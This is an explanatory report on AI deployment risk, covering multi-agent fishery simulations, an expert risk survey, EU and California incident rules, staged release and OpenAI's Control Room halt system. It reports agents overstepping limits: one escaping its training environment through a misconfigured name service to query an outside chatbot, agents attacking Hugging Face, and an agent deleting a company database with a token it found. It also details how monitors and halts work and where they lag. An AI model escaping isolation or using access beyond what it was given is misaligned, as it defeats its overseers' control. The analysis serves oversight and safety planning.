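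In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) repeated the test with eight more recent models and made the fishery harder to sustain. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game, for a total of 35 per round. In two of the three versions, the lake's capacity shrank during the game. Some groups could write laws, such as catch limits, and vote on them. The table shows how often the fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active. Each percentage is based on 40 runs.

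| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 72.5% | 85% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 20% | 22.5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 20% | 25% |

The effect of the laws was too small to rule out chance. The decline in the lake's capacity had a much larger effect. Groups that usually looked after a stable lake failed about four times in five when it became less productive. In the second version, all the agents could have survived by saving fish in the early rounds. In the third, the catch alone could not feed all five agents, so they could not all survive without a reserve.

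The agents often proposed laws to remove a member and then voted them down. Rehm had them vote repeatedly on one such law, changing only how it took effect. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and voters could see who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Canada's fisheries minister faced a similar choice in 1989, since particular people would have lost their jobs that year under a smaller quota.

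Other experiments suggest that a group's structure matters as much as the model's ability. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. *Worse Together* (2026) found that separate agents for each user often performed worse than a single coordinator, though not with every model or task.

Groups of agents can also take too little of a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two options, with at least six choosing the first and at least two the second. When the members of each group received different random numbers, the total number choosing the first option hardly changed, but the choices within groups became more mixed and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. Identical agents with identical information tend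 to make the same choice. In a fishery, such agents could send every boat to the same spawning ground or just as easily keep every boat in port.

The collapse rates are not forecasts for real fisheries. Mistakes do damage much faster in a lake whose fish double every month than they do at sea, and in real fisheries one ministry usually sets the quota for a whole national fleet. The agents also know more than any ministry. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a version with logistic growth, in which agents see the exact stock, its capacity and its trend, and receive a warning when the stock falls below 40% of capacity. These experiments test whether agents show restraint when the state of the stock is clear, whereas the state of the northern cod stock was unclear until it was nearly too late.

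### Environmental risks beyond fisheries

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) take a wider view in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They work for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society, and wrote the assessment for a project funded by the German government. They reviewed academic and other literature and interviewed six experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, two from each of three fields: agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews only illustrate a framework they drew from the literature. One person chose the sources for the review, without a systematic search.

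They separate systemic risks from AI's direct use of energy, water and materials. The two kinds of harm have different causes and remedies. A data centre can dry up a local water supply even if the software it runs makes excellent decisions, and cleaner power would help with that problem. It would not stop a quota formula in a spreadsheet from ruining a fishery, because the formula uses almost no electricity.

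Schön and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could spread environmental harm:

- Rebound effects, where greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource.
- Path dependence, where early choices make later alternatives too expensive.
- Integration into infrastructure, which lets a local failure spread.
- Conflicting objectives, where a system optimises profit or speed and ignores the environment.
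- Biased data, which can make a system fail in places unlike those it learned from.
- Misinformation that weakens support for environmental policy.
- Excessive faith in technical solutions.

Conflicting objectives are the risk closest to misalignment. One example is a program that minimises supply chain costs and so chooses a shipping route that emits more carbon than rail. Biased data are more like the error in the fishery's growth rate. An expert on waste robots said that a model trained at one recycling plant had failed at another nearby. A quota program trained on one stock of cod may likewise work poorly for another.

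The northern cod are an example of the rebound effect from before AI. The Harris panel warned that better boats and fish-finding equipment increased the pressure on the stock and also hid that pressure, because managers underestimated how much effort went into each catch. AI that helps boats find fish could do both again, even if the quota program works well.

There is very little direct evidence that automated decisions damage ecosystems. Schön and colleagues mention that managers are starting to use AI in fisheries and forests, but say that large-scale disruption of ecosystems "remains unquantified". Bad quotas contributed to the cod collapse, and programs have set bad quotas in simulations, but no ecosystem is known to have collapsed because of an automated decision system.

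The lack of recorded cases is only mildly reassuring, because this kind of harm could be hard to notice and trace. PocketOS knew within hours that an agent had deleted its database, and the log showed which command had done it. A fishery program could be wrong for decades before the stock visibly shrank, and people would then have to separate its errors from the effects of cold water, seals and unreported catches. More than thirty years after the cod collapsed, scientists are still trying to separate the effects of the quotas from those other causes, even though people set the quotas in public.

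## Expert estimates of the risk and the rules for deployment

No power grid or ecosystem is known to have collapsed permanently because of an automated decision, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for their judgement instead. Lawmakers similarly have to decide which harms count as serious before most of them have happened.

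### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, researchers question the same people several times. Between rounds, participants see the others' answers and reasons, but not who gave them, and can then change their own answers. The anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to an eminent colleague.

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

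The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a similar scale. They rated each risk once under "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once under "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

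| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misaligned goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Multi-agent failure, which includes collusion between AI systems and cascading failures, remained at least 5% likely with mitigations, as did the other 23 risks. These figures cannot be added because the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system that hacked a power grid could count under either of the first two rows.

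The study listed infrastructure failure as one of ten kinds of harm that any of the risks might cause, not as a separate category. Environmental harm had its own category, at 12% even with mitigations, but the definition mostly concerned the energy and materials that AI uses. A program that ruined a fishery by setting bad quotas would not fit it well.

#### Whether the experts considered permanence

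Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether a loss would be permanent, and their severity scale grades reversibility only for environmental damage. The scale gives the extinction of a species as an example of severe harm, the fourth level, while its example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is several countries without power. Read literally, the scale ranks the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal above an extinction, although the power was back within a day. The world economy could also recover from a loss at the financial threshold of $100 billion, which is about eight hours of its output.

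In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the experts estimated P(C), the chance of a catastrophe, but not Q, the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards. If misaligned goals have a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that they cause a permanent loss is 0.17% when Q is 0.99 and 5.1% when Q is 0.7. Someone who thinks grids and economies nearly always recover could therefore accept the experts' figures and still favour early deployment.

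#### How much weight the estimates deserve

The study is good evidence of what a large group of specialists believed in late 2025, after they had read one another's reasons, but weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophes are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried experts may be more willing to answer such surveys. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard an estimate of 9% would be consistent with a forecast of 1%.

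The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates how much the average estimate might change with a different sample of similar experts. If the experts all share a mistaken assumption, a larger panel would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. If half of a panel estimates the risk at 2% and the other half at 32%, the average is 17%, an estimate no panelist gave. Some participants thought current AI could not have goals of its own, while others thought misalignment was unlikely but could be catastrophic within a short time.

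The fall from 17% to 9% suggests that the panel expected precautions to help, but the study cannot show which ones. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so participants may have imagined different policies. The researchers also did not ask them which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

The experts also judged that the public and users were most exposed to the risks, while governments and developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing them. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax is meant to correct this mismatch. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes on its website that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

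### What counts as irreversible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes irreversibility part of a legal test. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
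- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the infrastructure clause requires the harm to be irreversible. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Infrastructure incidents have the shortest deadline, at 2 days.

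If an AI controller had caused the Iberian blackout, the disruption would most naturally be classed as serious but not irreversible, because operators restored Spain's transmission grid in about 16 hours. The provider might still have to report any deaths or serious property damage, but on the slower timetable. A stoppage that caused no damage or injuries, such as the grounding of American flights in November 2026, might not have to be reported at all.

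On the other reading of the clause, lost time counts as an irreversible loss, as in Sunstein's tennis example, so every blackout is irreversible and the word no longer narrows the clause. A regulator could instead take "irreversible" to mean practically irreversible, but the short deadline would still be a problem, because two days after 100 large transformers had failed, engineers might still be finding out how many they could repair.

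The clause would work better without the word "irreversible". Early reports let other operators check for the same flaw while they can still prevent a permanent loss. Proof that the harm is permanent is a poor condition for reporting, though it may matter for compensation or punishment.

#### Which duties apply now

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes safety components in electricity supply and software that assesses claims for public benefits, but not trading programs or programs that set fishing quotas.

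The postponed duties include human oversight, which requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it halts in a safe state. The reporting article kept its original start date of August 2026. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems were also postponed, so it probably has little practical effect for now.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the European Commission gained the power to enforce a year later. This duty uses the same definition of "serious incident", so the difficulty with "irreversible" already matters.

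### California's thresholds and advice for industrial systems

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, regardless of whether it can be undone. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding falls in share prices.

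The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This last condition leaves out a large part of misalignment. A fishery program that depleted the fish stock while maximising the catch, as its owners had instructed, would not have evaded their control. The slow damage would also be hard to describe as a single incident, and wild fish may not be anyone's property.

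OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California and EU laws and calls the risks they regulate "systemic." Using one label may be convenient for a company, but a two-day blackout and a permanent one could be treated the same under California's law and differently under the EU's.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, and consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. Where possible, operators should send data out to the AI without giving it access to the plant's systems. The agencies also advise operators to plan for the AI to fail, and warn that staff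 who rely on automation may lose their manual skills.

| Source | Harm that matters | Role of irreversibility | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Four kinds of serious incident | Required for infrastructure only | Law, partly postponed |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | None | Law |
| Operational technology principles | Any threat to safe operation | Implicit in the advice on fallback | Voluntary |

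The voluntary principles come closest to addressing recovery because they cover what operators can still do after a failure, while the two laws mostly cover what went wrong and how badly.

### Stages and limits on authority

Staged release means giving a system more users or more powers only after it has done well with fewer. Unlike a regulatory sandbox, it is often something developers do without being told to, and it can begin before any customer is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

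| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With outside customers | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The step from research to internal use is large because the model can then reach the internet, employees' messages and the company's source code. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

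An AI model becomes harder to withdraw at each stage of release. OpenAI can stop a research job without consulting anyone, but withdrawing a public model interrupts its customers' work. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw the model because other people keep their copies.

Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that employees' use of a model built for long tasks had produced new kinds of failure. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This supports both learning from use and keeping the first group of users small. Problems can still appear at later stages, as the hidden defect in Microsoft's email servers showed.

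OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents even to continue a frontier training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can make an old argument obsolete.

Limits on authority are simpler and do not depend on predicting what a model will do. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had only allowed changes to web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Similarly, when OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, the company generally requires an automatic review that sends risky actions back to the user. Such limits should cover the speed and quantity of actions as well as their type. If a fishery program could change a quota by at most 5% a year, it could still make mistakes, but the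 ministry would have more time to discover them.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

OpenAI has twice paused work on its most capable models. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped some training of its newest model for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the company's first pause in development for safety reasons. OpenAI paused partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and partly because an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook from April 2025, required special safeguards at that level even during development.

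The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent doing a training task got out through a badly configured service that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

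Both pauses were fairly easy to reverse, and nobody outside the company depended on the work that stopped. They also relied on the company's own judgement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Anthropic may be right, but two companies with different opinions of their own safeguards will stop at different points.

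OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computer running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because that computer keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs it covers lose permission.

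#### Whether a halt comes in time

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, most of the time passed between the start of the human check and the decision to stop, so a faster switch would have saved almost no time.

How quickly a system must be halted depends on the harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the Iberian grid collapsed less than half a minute after the transformer disconnected. A halt that takes 35 seconds would have been too late for either, even if ordered at once. Knight Capital lost $460 million in about 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, a decision in the first minute followed by a 35-second shutdown would have limited the loss to about $16 million. The speed of the halt hardly matters for a fish stock that declines over decades.

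Stopping everything when the control system fails also makes sense only where stopping is safe. A training job can safely stop, but a controller that balances a power grid needs to hand over to people or simpler equipment, because a sudden stop could cause the blackout that the halt was supposed to prevent. The EU's phrase "a halt in a safe state" is therefore better than a demand for an off-switch, though on a grid somebody has to build that safe state in advance.

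#### What a halt leaves behind

A halt prevents a model from choosing further actions, but it does not reverse what the model has already done, such as sending an email. Some effects may also continue after the halt. Control Room refuses the model's next request for output, but if an agent has already started a deletion program on another company's computer, that program can finish without any more output from the model.

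Even a halt that works perfectly can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts and stops after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The owner then has to complete the transfer or reverse it, and needs a record of where the agent stopped.

Restoring a system from a backup can fail, so owners should test the process before they need it. The test should restore a copy of the real system, measure how long that takes, and include changes that other people have made since the backup. For effects that a backup cannot undo, owners need an agreed way to cancel, refund or compensate, and spare parts where equipment might break. The last resort is manual operation, which works only if staff still know how to do it.

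### What each view would demand

The three views of deployment would use these practices differently.

| Practice | Wait until more is known | Deploy early and learn | Guard against dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Expand after evidence that the next stage is safe | Start soon and expand as results arrive | Expand only while withdrawal stays affordable |
| Limits on authority | Forbid irreversible actions for now | Keep early mistakes small | Never give one system sole control of a vital service |
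| Manual fallback | Keep the old method running | Keep it at least until the pilot ends | Practise it for as long as the system is in use |
| Tested rollback | Require it before release | Require it, because failures are expected | Repeat the test as reliance grows |
| Halt in time | Prove it before release | Use it to end failed trials | Check that the organisation can work afterwards |

All three have reason to want limited authority, tested rollback and a reliable way to halt the system. In the fishery example, deploying the controller at once is worth 26 − 12η, where η is the chance that withdrawal fails, and waiting is worth 16. If η is 0.9, deployment is worth 15.2 and the owner should wait. If preparation reduces η to 0.2, deployment is worth 23.6, which all three would consider an improvement. People who worry about dependence would add that η will rise again unless the owner keeps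 practising withdrawal.

The two sides still disagree about who must provide the evidence. Supporters of waiting want developers to show that the next stage is safe, while supporters of early deployment would let it begin unless there is a specific reason for concern. They also disagree about costs, such as paying for a second team of biologists. People who expect to replace one quota program with a better one see the second team as a waste, while those who fear that all the programs share a flaw see it as insurance.

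These practices help least when a single step does permanent damage. For example, nobody can test the release of a self-spreading organism on a tenth of an ecosystem if the organism will spread to the rest. The usual safeguard is human approval, but it is weak if the person approving cannot predict the consequences. For such actions, the choice is again between waiting and accepting the risk.
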